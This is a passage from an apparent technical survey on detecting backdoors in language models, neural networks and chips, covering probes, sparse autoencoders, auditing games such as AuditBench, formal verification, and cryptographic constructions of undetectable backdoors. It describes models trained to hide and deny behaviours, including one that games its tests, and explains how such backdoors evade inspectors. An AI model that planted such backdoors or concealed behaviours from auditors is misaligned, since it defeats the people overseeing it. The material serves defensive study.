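Such a probe is more useful as an alarm on a system in use than as an inspection before purchase. Anthropic built the probe without using the trigger, but the probe's score is high only when the trigger is in the prompt. On a million ordinary prompts, the backdoored model's scores would all be low, much as a clean model's would. As an alarm, the probe needs a very low false-positive rate, since even 1% would mean 10,000 false alarms per million prompts.

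Reese and colleagues tested probes on a wider range of backdoors. They used 40 language models from the TrojAI programme, each with one or more fixed trigger phrases that led to fixed responses. For every backdoor, they trained a probe on the output of each of the model's layers, this time using examples that contained the real trigger. In another version, the clean examples contained the last word of the trigger, so that a probe could not succeed just by recognising that word.

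The best probe for each backdoor had an average ROC-AUC of 0.935. This score is slightly inflated because the researchers chose the best layer using the same test data they scored it on. Performance usually stopped improving after about the fourth layer, which suggests that the model computes whether the trigger is present in its early layers.

The average combines results from models trained in two different ways. The best probes averaged 0.998 on models where training had always placed the malicious response directly after the trigger, but 0.865 where it had placed the response anywhere later in the text. Placement affected the results much more than the length of the trigger, the amount of poisoned data or the number of training rounds. An attacker could use the variable placement with no obvious extra effort. The probes also had the advantage of training on the trigger itself.

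### Sparse autoencoders

A probe answers one question that its maker has thought of in advance. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt to list everything that a layer represents. It is a small extra network that learns to rewrite the layer's activity x as a sum of standard patterns, called features:

x ≈ b + h₁d₁ + h₂d₂ + … + hₙdₙ.

Each dⱼ is a fixed pattern, hⱼ measures how strongly that pattern is present, and b is a constant. There are usually many more features than neurons, but training forces nearly all the h values to be zero for any one piece of text. With luck, each feature corresponds to something a person can name. Reese and colleagues found features for quantities, for relative time and for words connected with music. If one feature stood for the trigger, an inspector reading the list might notice it.

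They looked for such a feature in a question-answering model whose trigger word was "playfully". They trained a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features for each of the model's 12 layers, and did the same for a clean model. They collected passages with the trigger, passages without it, and passages with the harmless word "talkative". To keep the subject matter from affecting the result, they recorded the features only at neutral words such as a year or the name of a city.

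If the autoencoder had learned a trigger feature, adding the trigger should have changed the set of active features more in the poisoned model than in the clean one. In several layers, the sets with and without the trigger did overlap less in the poisoned model. But so did the sets for different passages that all lacked the trigger, so the trigger was not the cause. Reese and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the autoencoders learned anything about the backdoor. They had only one poisoned model and one clean one, and they knew the trigger from the start.

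### Finding a trigger feature and controlling the behaviour

In *LLM Forensics*, a 2026 study from the French research institute Inria, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues got clearer results but also found a complication. They used language models that switch from English to French after the phrase "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat" and to German after another phrase. This payload is harmless, and a program can recognise it. They trained sparse autoencoders at many points in models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters, then looked for features that were active at the end of the trigger. As controls, they used ordinary training text and plain translation requests, because a feature that also responds to those may only represent French.

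They measured each feature by its F1 score, which combines precision P, the share of its activations that occur on triggers, and recall R, the share of triggers on which it is active:

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

In the last layer, for example, the best feature for the French trigger was active on 95% of triggers, but only 19% of its activations were on triggers, so its F1 was 0.32. The output words it made more likely were mostly common French ones, so the researchers regard it as a sign of the language the model had already chosen. In the middle of the larger model, some features identified the trigger perfectly, with an F1 of 1.

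The researchers then tested whether these features influenced the output. In one test, they set the selected features to zero on prompts with the trigger and checked whether the model still changed language. In the other, they added a feature's pattern to prompts without the trigger and checked whether the model began to write French or German.

Features that detected a trigger perfectly often failed both tests. Each layer of these models has an attention component and a processing component, which both add their results to a running total, called the residual stream, that passes from layer to layer. Features from all three places could identify the French trigger perfectly, but those from the two components had almost no effect on the language of the answers. In the residual stream, removing the selected features reduced the rate of French answers from 82% to 3%, and adding one feature produced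 French answers to 89% of prompts without a trigger. For German, removing features from the residual stream could completely stop the switch to German, but adding one almost never caused it. The researchers think this is because the models had seen little German in training.

A feature that responds only to a strange phrase is good evidence that the phrase is special, but deleting the feature may leave the backdoor working. Similarly, Khilar found that undoing the suspicious changes to a network's weights left the backdoor almost intact.

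Antoun and colleagues also tried a version closer to a real inspection, in which the autoencoder never saw the trigger during training. It still learned features that could switch the language, one of which produced German on 93% of ordinary prompts. But just passing the model's activity through these autoencoders damaged the backdoor, so the researchers could not test whether removing the features would stop it. They also still needed prompts with the trigger to work out which features were linked to it. An inspector without those prompts would see only that the model has features for French and German, as any bilingual model would. The researchers tried a model with 24 billion parameters too, but its autoencoders did not train reliably.

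### Auditing games

All these experimenters knew what they were looking for. In an auditing game, one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour, and a second group has to find it without being told what it is. Marks and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model they had trained to seek high scores from the system grading it in training, whether or not its answers were good, and to conceal this. Three of the four teams of human auditors discovered the objective. In a later game by Taylor and colleagues, the models deliberately did badly on tests of ability, and black-box access was not enough to identify them.

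Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) point out in *AuditBench* that human teams are hard to recruit and cannot repeat an audit once they know the answer. They replaced the human auditors with an AI agent and built 56 models for it to examine, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. These include a preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions and giving only positive feedback to users from Anthropic. The researchers installed each behaviour in two ways, using either example conversations or invented documents that describe the model as having it. They then trained the models to deny the behaviour, also in two ways, which gave four versions of each behaviour.

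The agent, based on the language model Claude Haiku 4.5, could chat with the suspect model and use one additional tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it had to make ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and it succeeded if any was right. The researchers ran it 16 times for each combination of suspect model and tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5% of runs. The most successful tools did not look inside the model. One had a second language model write many different openings, which the suspect model continued as plain text instead of as a conversation. This raised the success rate to 58.0%. Another made the suspect model write the user's side of the conversation, much as the Microsoft scanner does, and reached 53.2%. It exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic because the model kept inventing users who said they worked there. None of the white-box tools helped with that behaviour.

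White-box tools helped only with some models. They raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training to deny it. With the stronger training, the agent did slightly worse with white-box tools than with chat alone. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in particular cases. One model was selectively critical of AI regulation. The agent discovered this in 1 of 16 runs with chat alone and in 8 of 16 with an autoencoder, which had shown features related to regulation. Two of the black-box tools, however, led to 15 successes out of 16 on the same model.

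Part of the problem was that the agent did not always recognise what the evidence meant. One model cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers that the tests expected. The agent was shown autoencoder features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but it kept asking general questions about coding and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents to make better use of such clues. They also think that their models may be easier to audit than models whose bad behaviour arose more gradually, because brief, narrow training tends to leave clear traces.

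These success rates are hard to turn into assurance about a model. Every model in the collection had a hidden behaviour, and the agent had to offer ten guesses each time, so the experiment gives no false-positive rate. The results also varied with the training method. Averaged over all the tools, the agent succeeded on 51.3% of runs with the easiest group of models and 22.2% with the hardest. An inspector would not know which group an unfamiliar model resembled.

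### Choosing a part that people can inspect

The designer of a new system can avoid parts that are too complicated to check. Dorschel and colleagues recommend a modest version of this for chips. The matching pairs in a cell library are easy to list, so designers of high-security chips can set their software not to use them. They expect this to have little effect on a chip's area or speed.

*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) concerns inspections under a disarmament treaty, where inspectors might need to confirm from an object's radiation that it is a real nuclear warhead, without learning how the warhead works. The measuring device has to satisfy both the host country, which worries that it will leak secrets, and the inspectors, who worry that it will approve a fake. Engineers have built prototypes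 for almost thirty years, but have found it difficult to show that the electronics contain no hidden switches or side channels, and no design has won wide acceptance.

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype around the 6502, a 1970s processor with about 4,200 transistors. Its features are about 8 micrometres across, large enough to see with an ordinary light microscope. A person looking at one transistor a minute could get through all of them in 70 hours. The 28 nm chip in the Bochum study has nearly 1.5 million cells, which would take about 2.8 years without a break at one cell a minute.

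The processor's age also helps because its designers had no idea that anyone would use it to inspect warheads, so they had no reason to plan a backdoor for that purpose. This applies only to the original design, and one side could have since replaced the chip with a modern imitation. Both sides would therefore have to examine the actual chip, or others from the same stock, as well as the memory and detector electronics. The approach also requires a job simple enough for a processor of that age, so it would not help a buyer whose system needs a modern chip or a large neural network.

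## Proving that a forbidden behaviour cannot occur

An inspector who has examined all 4,200 transistors of an old processor still has to work out what they do together. In formal verification, a computer does this by turning the design into mathematical statements and trying to prove that no input can produce a specified behaviour. A proof covers every input without testing each one, just as the identity (n + 1)² = n² + 2n + 1 covers every number.

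In the comparator chip, the key replaces the encrypted message only when one AND gate outputs 1. That requires all 64 comparisons to match, which fixes every bit of the message. A solver, which is a program that decides whether a set of logical conditions can all hold at once, can follow this chain backwards and report the trigger almost immediately. Random testing would take centuries. The attacker could block this route by scrambling the message with a function such as SHA-256 before comparing it, because the solver would then have to invert the function. (Cryptography limits other kinds of inspection in a similar way.)

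### Stating what must not happen

A proof needs an exact statement, and it is easy to choose the wrong one. For example, "no input makes this chip output its key" is false even for a clean chip if the key is 64 bits long, the same length as the blocks it encrypts. With any given key, encryption turns the 2⁶⁴ possible messages into 2⁶⁴ different blocks, so one message must encrypt to the key itself.

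A better statement to prove is that every output block is the correct encryption of its message. A proof of this rules out any payload that alters the output blocks, whatever the trigger. But it does not cover the chip's timing, extra pins or the radio antenna described earlier, so an attacker could use any of these. An engineer can add a statement about each, but no finite list of such statements amounts to "no unwanted function".

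Equivalence checking, one of the formal methods that Tehranipoor lists, avoids some of this work. It proves that two versions of a design, such as the original code and the list of gates that design software produces from it, compute the same outputs. This can expose a Trojan that the software added, but not one in the original code.

### Proofs over many clock cycles

A circuit with memory can respond differently to the same input at different times, so a proof has to cover sequences of inputs. Bounded model checking does this for a fixed number of clock cycles, k. Let s₀ be the contents of the memory elements at the start, sᵢ their contents after i cycles, and xᵢ the input that takes the circuit from sᵢ to sᵢ₊₁. The engineer asks a solver for values that satisfy

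Start(s₀) and Next(s₀, x₀, s₁) and … and Next(sₖ₋₁, xₖ₋₁, sₖ) and [Bad(s₀) or … or Bad(sₖ)].

Start describes the circuit after a reset, Next describes what its gates do in one cycle, and Bad describes the forbidden behaviour. Any solution is an input sequence that causes the behaviour. If the solver proves that none exists, no input sequence can cause the behaviour within k cycles.

A behaviour that does not occur in the first k cycles may still occur at cycle k + 1. Suppose a Trojan counts clock cycles from the last reset and releases the key when the count reaches N. A check with k = N − 1 would miss the release by one cycle. The attacker can make N far larger than any practical k. On a chip that runs at a billion cycles a second, a 48-bit counter could delay the release for a little over three days, while a check of 1,000 cycles covers a millionth of a second.

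An inductive proof covers all cycles with two checks. The engineer shows that the circuit starts in an acceptable state, and that one cycle from any acceptable state leads to another acceptable state. The second check fails for the counting Trojan, because a state with the count at N − 1 is acceptable and the next state is not. The solver can find the N − 1 state without counting up to it.

The second check can also fail on a clean circuit. Suppose a counter runs from 0 to 4 and then returns to 0, and the engineer wants to prove that it never reaches 7. The check considers every count other than 7, including 6, which would lead to 7. It therefore fails, even though the counter never reaches 6. The engineer can instead prove the stronger statement that the count never exceeds 4. This is true at the start, every cycle preserves it, and it implies that the count is never 7. Software can often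 find such a statement. When it cannot, the engineer does not know whether the check failed because of a Trojan or because of a state that the circuit never enters.

Large circuits are also harder to verify because each memory element doubles the number of possible states. A circuit with 300 memory elements has more states than the observable universe has atoms. Solvers avoid listing every state, but they still sometimes fail. For an undergraduate thesis, *Hardware Trojan Detection using ATPG and Model Checking*, Cruz (2017) ran random tests for up to millions of cycles, noted which branches of the design code had never run, and used a model checker to try to prove each one unreachable. If a branch was reachable, the checker returned inputs that reached it. This method exposed Trojans in two versions of a serial-port circuit, one in about 11 minutes and the other in an hour, but the checker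 ran out of memory on two custom encryption circuits.

Cruz then tried versions of the circuits in which the manufacturing-test chain left out some memory elements. The model checker handled only the part outside the chain, and a test generator handled the rest. This combination found the Trojans in the two custom circuits in 8 and 38 seconds.

In two other encryption circuits, the checker activated the Trojans but the inspection still missed them. Cruz detected Trojans by comparing a circuit's outputs with those of a clean design given the same inputs, but these Trojans sent the key through an added output that the clean design lacked.

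### Following the key through the circuit

Information-flow tracking is better suited to Trojans of that kind. It gives every wire a label, which is 1 if the wire's value could reveal something about the key and 0 otherwise. For an AND gate with inputs a and b and labels A and B, the rule is

output label = A·B + A·b + B·a,

with products and sums again standing for AND and OR. If a carries part of the key and b is an ordinary 0, the gate outputs 0 whatever the key is, so the label is 0. If b is 1, the output equals a and the label is 1. The engineer adds these rules to the model of the circuit and tries to prove that the label on a given output is never 1.

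Encrypted messages also depend on the key, so their labels would be 1 even on a clean chip. The engineer therefore has to make an exception by resetting the label where encryption finishes. In the comparator chip, the key bypasses that point, so its label reaches the output and the proof fails. The proof would also fail if an added output carried the key. But a Trojan inside the encryption block could exploit the exception, for example by skipping most of the scrambling so that the supposedly encrypted message reveals the key.

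Proofs take expertise that a buyer may lack. Under proof-carrying hardware, which Love, Jin and Makris developed for bought-in circuit blocks in 2012, the supplier does the difficult part. The two sides agree on a list of security statements, and the supplier delivers the design with a proof of each one in a formal language. The buyer runs a program that checks every step, which is usually much easier than finding the proof. The buyer does not have to trust the supplier, because a sound checker will reject any attempt to prove a false statement. The buyer does have to trust the checker, the translation of the design into the proof's language and the choice of statements. The proof also covers only the design, and a dishonest foundry could still alter the chips. (A chip can also prove each result as it runs, which protects the user without showing that the chip is clean.)

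### Bounding a neural network's output

For a neural network, the engineer usually chooses a region of inputs, such as all images that differ slightly from a given one, and tries to prove that the output is acceptable for every input in that region. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output their total input if it is positive and 0 otherwise.

Suppose one pixel x can take any value from 0 to 1 and the rest of the image is fixed. Two neurons compute

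a = max(0, x + 0.5) and b = max(0, x − 0.5),

and the network chooses the attacker's class if b − a + 0.25 is positive. Over the whole range of x, a lies between 0.5 and 1.5, and b lies between 0 and 0.5. These bounds allow a result as high as 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25, so they do not rule out the attack. But they combine the largest b, which occurs when x is 1, with the smallest a, which occurs when x is 0.

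Splitting the range of x in half shows that no value of x can produce the attacker's class. When x is at most 0.5, b is 0 and a is at least 0.5, so the result is at most −0.25. When x is above 0.5, b is at most 0.5 and a is at least 1, so the result is again at most −0.25.

The split is at the point where b switches on. If 100 neurons could each be on or off within the region, there could be as many as 2¹⁰⁰ cases. In 2017, Katz and colleagues proved that verifying ReLU networks is NP-complete. This means that a method that was fast on every network would also give a fast method for a large family of logic puzzles, and nobody knows of one. The connection is easy to see, because a neuron can represent one condition of a puzzle. If p, q and r are each 0 or 1, then

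max(0, 1 − p − q − (1 − r))

is 1 when the condition "p or q or not r" fails and 0 when it holds. With one such neuron for each condition, the neurons add up to 0 only if every condition holds. Asking whether the network can output 0 on such inputs is the same as asking whether the puzzle has a solution.

### What current tools can handle

NP-completeness concerns the hardest cases, and many practical ones are easier. An annual competition tests what verification tools can solve. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that 13 tools took part in July 2026. Eight teams had entered the year before (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*). The 2026 tasks included 100 logic puzzles with up to 100 variables, encoded as ReLU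 networks, and four tools solved them all.

The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 3,164 of the 3,373 tasks in the main track, either by proving the statement or by finding an input that violates it. The table gives some of its results.

| Task | Parameters | What each statement covers | Solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety certificates for control systems | 1,000 to 4,000 | Every state within set limits, with 2 to 6 input numbers | 12 of 12 |
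| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Ranges of five flight readings | 186 of 186 |
| Image classifier (TinyImageNet) | 3.6 million | Small changes to one image | 177 of 200 |
| Image classifier (VGG16) | 138 million | Changes to between one and all of the pixels of one image | 18 of 18 |

The collision-avoidance tasks show how much the tools have improved. When researchers first attempted them, some took days and others never finished. In 2026, three tools solved all of them with a limit of about two minutes per task.

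The range of inputs a proof must cover seems to matter at least as much as the size of the network. The control-system proofs come closest to what a backdoor inspection needs because they cover every state the system could be in, but those networks are tiny. A proof about VGG16 covers only one image and certain changes to it, so a trigger could still work on any other image.

Language models are further out of reach. One set of tasks is to check whether small changes to an image can mislead a vision transformer, which has the same basic architecture as a language model. The two networks in that set have at most 76,000 parameters, and a language model with 8 billion is about 100,000 times larger. Another set, on image generators, includes vision transformers among networks of up to 68 million parameters, but only five input numbers can vary. A third set involved text, but the network to verify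 had only about 4,000 parameters. It classified sentences that a separate language model had already turned into lists of 30 numbers, so the proofs do not cover a backdoor in that language model.

The tools can also be wrong. Ladner and colleagues recorded 94 incorrect answers or invalid counterexamples from the tool in fourth place, and one from the winner. Rounding causes problems for all of them, because many tools analyse the network using exact numbers, while the network runs on approximate ones. An attacker who knew the tool might try to hide a trigger that exploits this difference. In the long term, the organisers want to require each tool to supply a proof that others can check, much as in proof-carrying hardware.

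In one set of 60 tasks, the tools had to find violations designed to be hard for ordinary gradient-based search to find. Finding them resembles searching for a planted trigger. The winner found 45, while a deliberately simple tool that combined gradient search with basic bounds found none.

AI may speed up the development of such tools. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built Vibecheck in two months by having a language model write the code. It came second overall and solved 3,108 of the main-track tasks, and the organisers recorded no incorrect answers.

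### Proving that no small patch is a trigger

In *Verifying Neural Networks Against Backdoor Attacks*, Pham and Sun (2022) apply these techniques to backdoors in image classifiers. They assume that the trigger is a patch of known size that replaces the same pixels in every image, and that it makes the classifier assign at least a chosen share of images, such as 90%, to one class.

The method checks each possible position for the patch. It lets the pixels in the patch take any value from 0 to 1, keeps the rest of an image fixed, and uses bounds to derive the conditions the patch must meet to put that image in the target class. It does this for a group of images, then uses a solver to check whether any patch could meet all the conditions together. If none can at any position, no patch can put the whole group in the target class. Because the bounds are loose, a patch that the solver finds may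 not work, so the method then uses an optimiser to look for one that does.

Sampling extends the result from one group to images in general. A patch that works on 90% of images would work on all five images in a random group with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%, so the method could prove at most about 41% of groups safe. If it proves nearly all sampled groups safe, such a patch almost certainly does not exist. Random tests can miss the input an attacker chose, but this proof covers every patch. The method samples only the images, and a trigger of this kind has to work on most of them.

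Pham and Sun first tested the proof step alone on 51 clean networks, nearly all small, that recognise handwritten digits. They considered patches of 3 by 3 pixels and ten target classes per network, which made 510 tasks. In 455 of these, they proved that no patch could make the network put all of the first 100 test images in the target class (leaving out images that it already misread or put in that class). This guarantee is fairly weak, because it does not rule out a patch that fools all but one of the images.

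The full method gives a stronger guarantee but takes longer, so they tried it on only six small networks. With groups of five images and a 90% threshold, it cleared three networks for every class and a fourth for nine of the ten. Many other runs reached a time limit of two or ten hours. Part of the running time comes from the statistical test, which needed at least 95 groups in their worked example. If a trigger that worked on 90% of images existed, the chance of proving even ten groups in a row safe would be about one in 7,500, so a different test might need far fewer groups.

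They also trained 45 networks on poisoned data, with a white square as the trigger. The backdoor worked on at least 80% of suitable images in 33 of them, and the method recovered the exact square in all 33. In one clean network, the method found patches for two classes that worked at least 80% of the time, so it can also find triggers that nobody planted.

These guarantees do not cover triggers outside the assumed class, such as a reflection whose position depends on the image. An inspector can allow for an unknown shape by checking a larger square that would contain it, but the bounds loosen as the square grows, until the result is inconclusive. The method still clearly improved on an earlier one based on adding random noise, which Pham and Sun say could certify only against two-pixel triggers on a toy network.

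### Using an explanation to shorten the proof

Bounds become loose in large networks partly because they are calculated without using knowledge of how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues used such knowledge to shorten proofs about small transformers trained to pick the largest number in a short list. The simplest way to prove such a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible list, which takes about 16.8 million runs for lists of four numbers from 0 to 63. If an engineer can show that the network gives more attention to larger numbers, a proof can cover many lists at once.

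The researchers wrote 102 proof strategies and found that shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of the mechanism. Where the understanding was incomplete, the proof had to allow for the worst case, and these allowances accumulated. This is a serious problem for ruling out backdoors, because a backdoor needs only one wrong answer, and a proof that the network is right on at least 99.9% of lists would still allow more than 16,000.

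*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) describes checks on a larger model, GPT-2, which has 124 million parameters. The checks test whether the model's next token stays the same when the numbers that represent the text change slightly. For changes within a radius of 0.002, the method certified 40% of 50 samples. The method multiplies its error estimate by 2, a factor chosen from experiments, so its certificates are not strict proofs. A factor of 1.5 raised the share to 54% but produced some false certificates. A radius that small probably includes no real change of wording, so the result does not rule out a trigger phrase.

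### Guarantees for advanced AI

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues argue in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) that the most powerful AI systems should nevertheless come with quantitative guarantees. They propose a safety specification that defines mathematically which effects are acceptable, a world model that predicts the effects of the system's actions, and a verifier that produces a checkable proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model. They would accept a bound on the probability of harm where a proof is unavailable.

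They argue in part that tests are not enough, pointing out that OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, yet users got around its safeguards within a day of its release. They also draw a comparison with civil engineering, where about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, but a deeper theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

The comparison is less reassuring for backdoors because an attacker, unlike traffic or weather, can deliberately exploit mistakes in an engineer's calculations. A proof that relies on a world model holds only for the effects in that model, and an attacker can choose a payload that the model leaves out. Dalrymple and colleagues say that the model should include every future effect relevant to safety, and should overestimate the possibilities where it cannot be exact. That may be achievable for a machine with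 a narrow job, but it is hard to see how it could be done for a general-purpose assistant. Dalrymple and colleagues also acknowledge that terms such as "harm" are difficult to define formally, and suggest using several specifications together or a definition suited to a particular setting.

Current tools cannot verify networks of the size the proposal covers, but the proposal does not always require that. The guarantee applies to the whole system, including the hardware and software around the AI, so engineers could instead prove that a simple component blocks forbidden actions. If a model controls a valve, they could prove that the component never lets the valve open above a certain pressure, whatever the model's weights contain. But if the model writes code, the component would have to recognise every security flaw, and nobody has a formal definition of those.

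## What no inspection can find

An attacker who knows how FANCI or Khilar's weight scores work can design a backdoor that passes them. If the defender then improves the method, the attacker can improve the backdoor. Since 2022, cryptographers have proved that in some kinds of system an attacker can build a backdoor that no practical method could find, including methods not yet invented. Each proof relies on assumptions about what the attacker controls, what the inspector can see and how the system is built, and many real systems don't meet the assumptions of any of these proofs.

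### What "undetectable" means

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, define the term by comparing two trainers. An honest trainer runs an agreed training program and delivers the resulting model. A dishonest trainer runs a different program, which produces a model and a secret key. Anyone with the key can change any input slightly so that the model gives the opposite answer. An inspector receives one model, doesn't know which trainer it came from, and applies some test A. The backdoor is undetectable if, for every efficient test, the difference

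P[A flags a backdoored model] − P[A flags a clean model]

is negligible. The two probabilities are the test's detection rate and its false-positive rate. A test could therefore flag 90% of backdoored models only by flagging about 90% of clean ones too.

"Efficient" means that the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, and "negligible" means that the difference shrinks faster than one over any such power. Both definitions describe what happens as systems grow, so they do not give a figure for a network of a particular size.

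This kind of undetectability is computational, so it depends on an unproved assumption that some mathematical problem is too hard to solve in a reasonable time. A faster method for solving that problem could expose the backdoor. Statistical undetectability is stronger because it holds against every test, even one with unlimited computing time.

Both kinds are relative to the agreed training program, because a clean model is one that program would have produced. A proof for one type of network therefore does not apply to another.

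### A trigger that only its owner can make

Goldwasser and colleagues give the example of a bank that hires a company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company wants to sell approvals to people who would otherwise be refused, by telling them how to adjust a few unimportant digits in their applications.

A checksum is one way to do this. The company divides the numbers in an application into n groups and picks a secret bit for each group, which specifies whether the count of non-negative numbers in that group must be odd or even. If all n groups match, the altered network ignores its normal calculation and answers according to the sign of one chosen number. A random choice of secret bits matches any given application with probability 2⁻ⁿ, and the company can make any application match by changing the sign of at most one number in each group. But someone can find the secret bits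 by reading the network, or work them out by collecting enough doctored applications.

The researchers therefore replace the checksum with a digital signature. In a signature scheme, the owner uses a secret signing key to compute a signature for a message, and anyone can check it with the public verification key. Without the signing key, no one can efficiently produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing signatures on many others. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, and nearly all cryptography assumes that there are.

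Let f be the original classifier, and treat each input as three parts: the main contents w, one bit y for the desired answer, and a string σ. The altered classifier is

g(w, y, σ) = y if σ is a valid signature of (w, y), and f(w, y, σ) otherwise.

To use the backdoor, the company sets y to "approve", signs the application and writes the signature into the unimportant digits.

Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient tester can find even one input on which f and g differ. The two classifiers differ only on inputs that contain a valid signature, so a tester who found one would have produced a signature without the signing key, which the proof assumes no efficient tester can do. A trusted copy of the original therefore does not help a black-box tester, because the suspect classifier and the copy will give the same answer on every input the tester can find.

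Reading the weights does not reveal a trigger either, because the network contains only the verification key. Trigger inversion and a solver working backwards from the payload, as it did with the comparator, would both fail because they would have to forge a signature. According to *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026), Draguns and colleagues did something similar in 2024 by building cryptographic operations directly into the weights of a transformer.

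An inspector who can read the network might still notice the part that checks signatures. Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it. They show that for some signature schemes the check needs only four layers, so it can run alongside a deep network without making it deeper. They could not prove that it would look like ordinary trained weights.

The same design would work in a chip. An attacker could replace the 64-bit comparator with a signature check, and no feasible test would release the key. But the check would need far more gates than the comparator, and anyone who compared the chip with a clean layout would see them.

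### Tampering only with the random numbers

To hide a backdoor from someone who reads every weight, Goldwasser and colleagues turned to networks in which many of the weights are random numbers that training never changes. In one type, called random Fourier features, the network computes

score(x) = Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

and answers yes or no according to the sign of the score. Each gᵢ is a list of random numbers from the normal distribution, bᵢ is a random offset, and training sets only the wᵢ.

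The dishonest trainer picks a secret list of numbers k, then draws each gᵢ so that gᵢ·k is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding k to an input x adds gᵢ·k inside each cosine. The whole number has no effect because the cosine repeats, and the half reverses the sign. For example, if gᵢ·x + bᵢ is 0.1, the cosine is about 0.81. Adding one half gives 0.6, where the cosine is about −0.81. Every term in the sum changes sign, so the score does too, and the network gives the opposite answer.

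To someone without k, the gᵢ look like ordinary random numbers. Telling the two apart is a problem called Continuous Learning With Errors, which is at least as hard as certain problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions). Encryption designed to withstand quantum computers relies on those lattice problems being hard. If they are hard, no efficient inspector can detect the backdoor, even with the full network, the training data and the random numbers.

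The researchers outline a similar construction for networks with one layer of random ReLU neurons. The weights vary slightly more along one secret direction that involves only a few of the inputs, and someone who knows the direction can raise the network's output by pushing an input along it. Detecting such a direction is called sparse principal component analysis, or sparse PCA. The evidence that it is hard comes from the planted clique problem, the task of detecting a group of people who all know each other within a large random network of acquaintances.

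In both constructions, the dishonest provider runs the agreed program on the agreed data and changes only the source of the random numbers. The provider could therefore give the customer a valid mathematical proof that every step of training was carried out correctly, even though the model contains a backdoor. The proof would rule out the backdoor only if it also covered the random numbers, for example by showing that the provider used numbers the customer had chosen.

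This result also limits formal proof. Suppose an agreed training program always produced classifiers with no adversarial examples, and someone wrote an efficient verifier that could prove this for most of them. In a backdoored version, every input has an adversarial example close by, so a sound verifier would never approve it. Because the verifier would approve most clean models, it would be an efficient test for the backdoor. No such test exists, so the verifier cannot exist either. A verifier might still work on other types of network, but on classifiers from this program it would nearly always have to return an inconclusive result, even for clean ones.

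These backdoors have a weakness that the signature does not. The doctored input is the original plus k, so anyone who sees both can subtract one from the other to find k and use the backdoor. The networks are also simpler than those in common use, which have many layers and adjust their initial random weights during training. Goldwasser and colleagues call the result a proof of concept.

In *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) raise a further objection to the random Fourier features construction. An outsider without the key can efficiently create adversarial examples stronger than those the key provides, an observation they credit to Miranda Christ and Sam Gunn. The proof of undetectability still holds, but a dishonest trainer would gain nothing from the key that other people could not get without it.

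### Hiding from every possible test

Bogdanov and colleagues construct a backdoor that is statistically undetectable and gives its owner a real advantage. They measure how well it hides by total variation distance. If a clean process produces each outcome x with probability p(x) and a backdoored one with probability q(x), the distance is

½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|.

The distance between a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 55% of the time is ½(0.05 + 0.05) = 0.05. No test based on one toss can have a detection rate that exceeds its false-positive rate by more than this. Flagging a coin whenever it lands heads reaches the limit, with a detection rate of 55% and a false-positive rate of 50%.

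Their backdoor is in the network's first layer, which multiplies the n input numbers by a matrix A of normally distributed random numbers to produce m numbers, where m is smaller than n. The dishonest trainer first chooses a secret list z, in which each entry is +1 or −1, then draws each row a of the matrix at random, subject to a·z being almost zero. With three inputs, z might be (1, −1, 1) and a row might be (0.4, 1.1, 0.7), so a·z is 0.4 − 1.1 + 0.7 = 0. The input (5, 2, 3) gives 6.3 in that row. Adding z changes the input to (6, 1, 4), which also gives 6.3. Because a·z is almost zero for every row, the later layers receive almost the same numbers for both inputs and produce almost the same output.

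The matrix is not quite as random as an honest one. An honest matrix also has some lists z that nearly cancel out, and the dishonest procedure is more likely to produce a matrix that has many of them. A matrix with twice the average number appears twice as often as it should. But when m is much smaller than n, almost all random matrices have close to the average number, so the distortion is small. The main theorem states that the total variation distance between clean and backdoored networks, including all their weights, is at most of order

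√(m/n),

apart from a logarithmic factor. This part of the theorem needs no assumption about hard problems.

It follows that every clean network of this type has the same flaw. It maps some pairs of inputs to almost the same output, and the dishonest trainer differs from the honest one in knowing how to find those pairs. An inspector therefore has almost nothing to look for in the network itself, because the backdoor consists mainly of the trainer's knowledge.

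That knowledge is valuable only if other people cannot obtain it. Bogdanov and colleagues define a backdoor's strength as

(smallest gap between two outputs that an efficient outsider can achieve) / (largest gap that the owner gets).

A strength above 1 means the key gives its owner an advantage. In this construction, the strength grows roughly as 2 to the power n/m, again assuming that lattice problems are hard. An outsider with unlimited computing time could find z by trying every list, so the advantage is only computational, although the hiding is statistical.

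### A small but measurable difference

The distance √(m/n) is greater than zero, and Bogdanov and colleagues give a simple test that comes close to the limit. The inspector adds up the squares of all the matrix entries. In a clean matrix, the total has a mean of mn and a standard deviation of √(2mn). In a backdoored matrix, each row has almost no component in the direction of z, which lowers the mean by about m.

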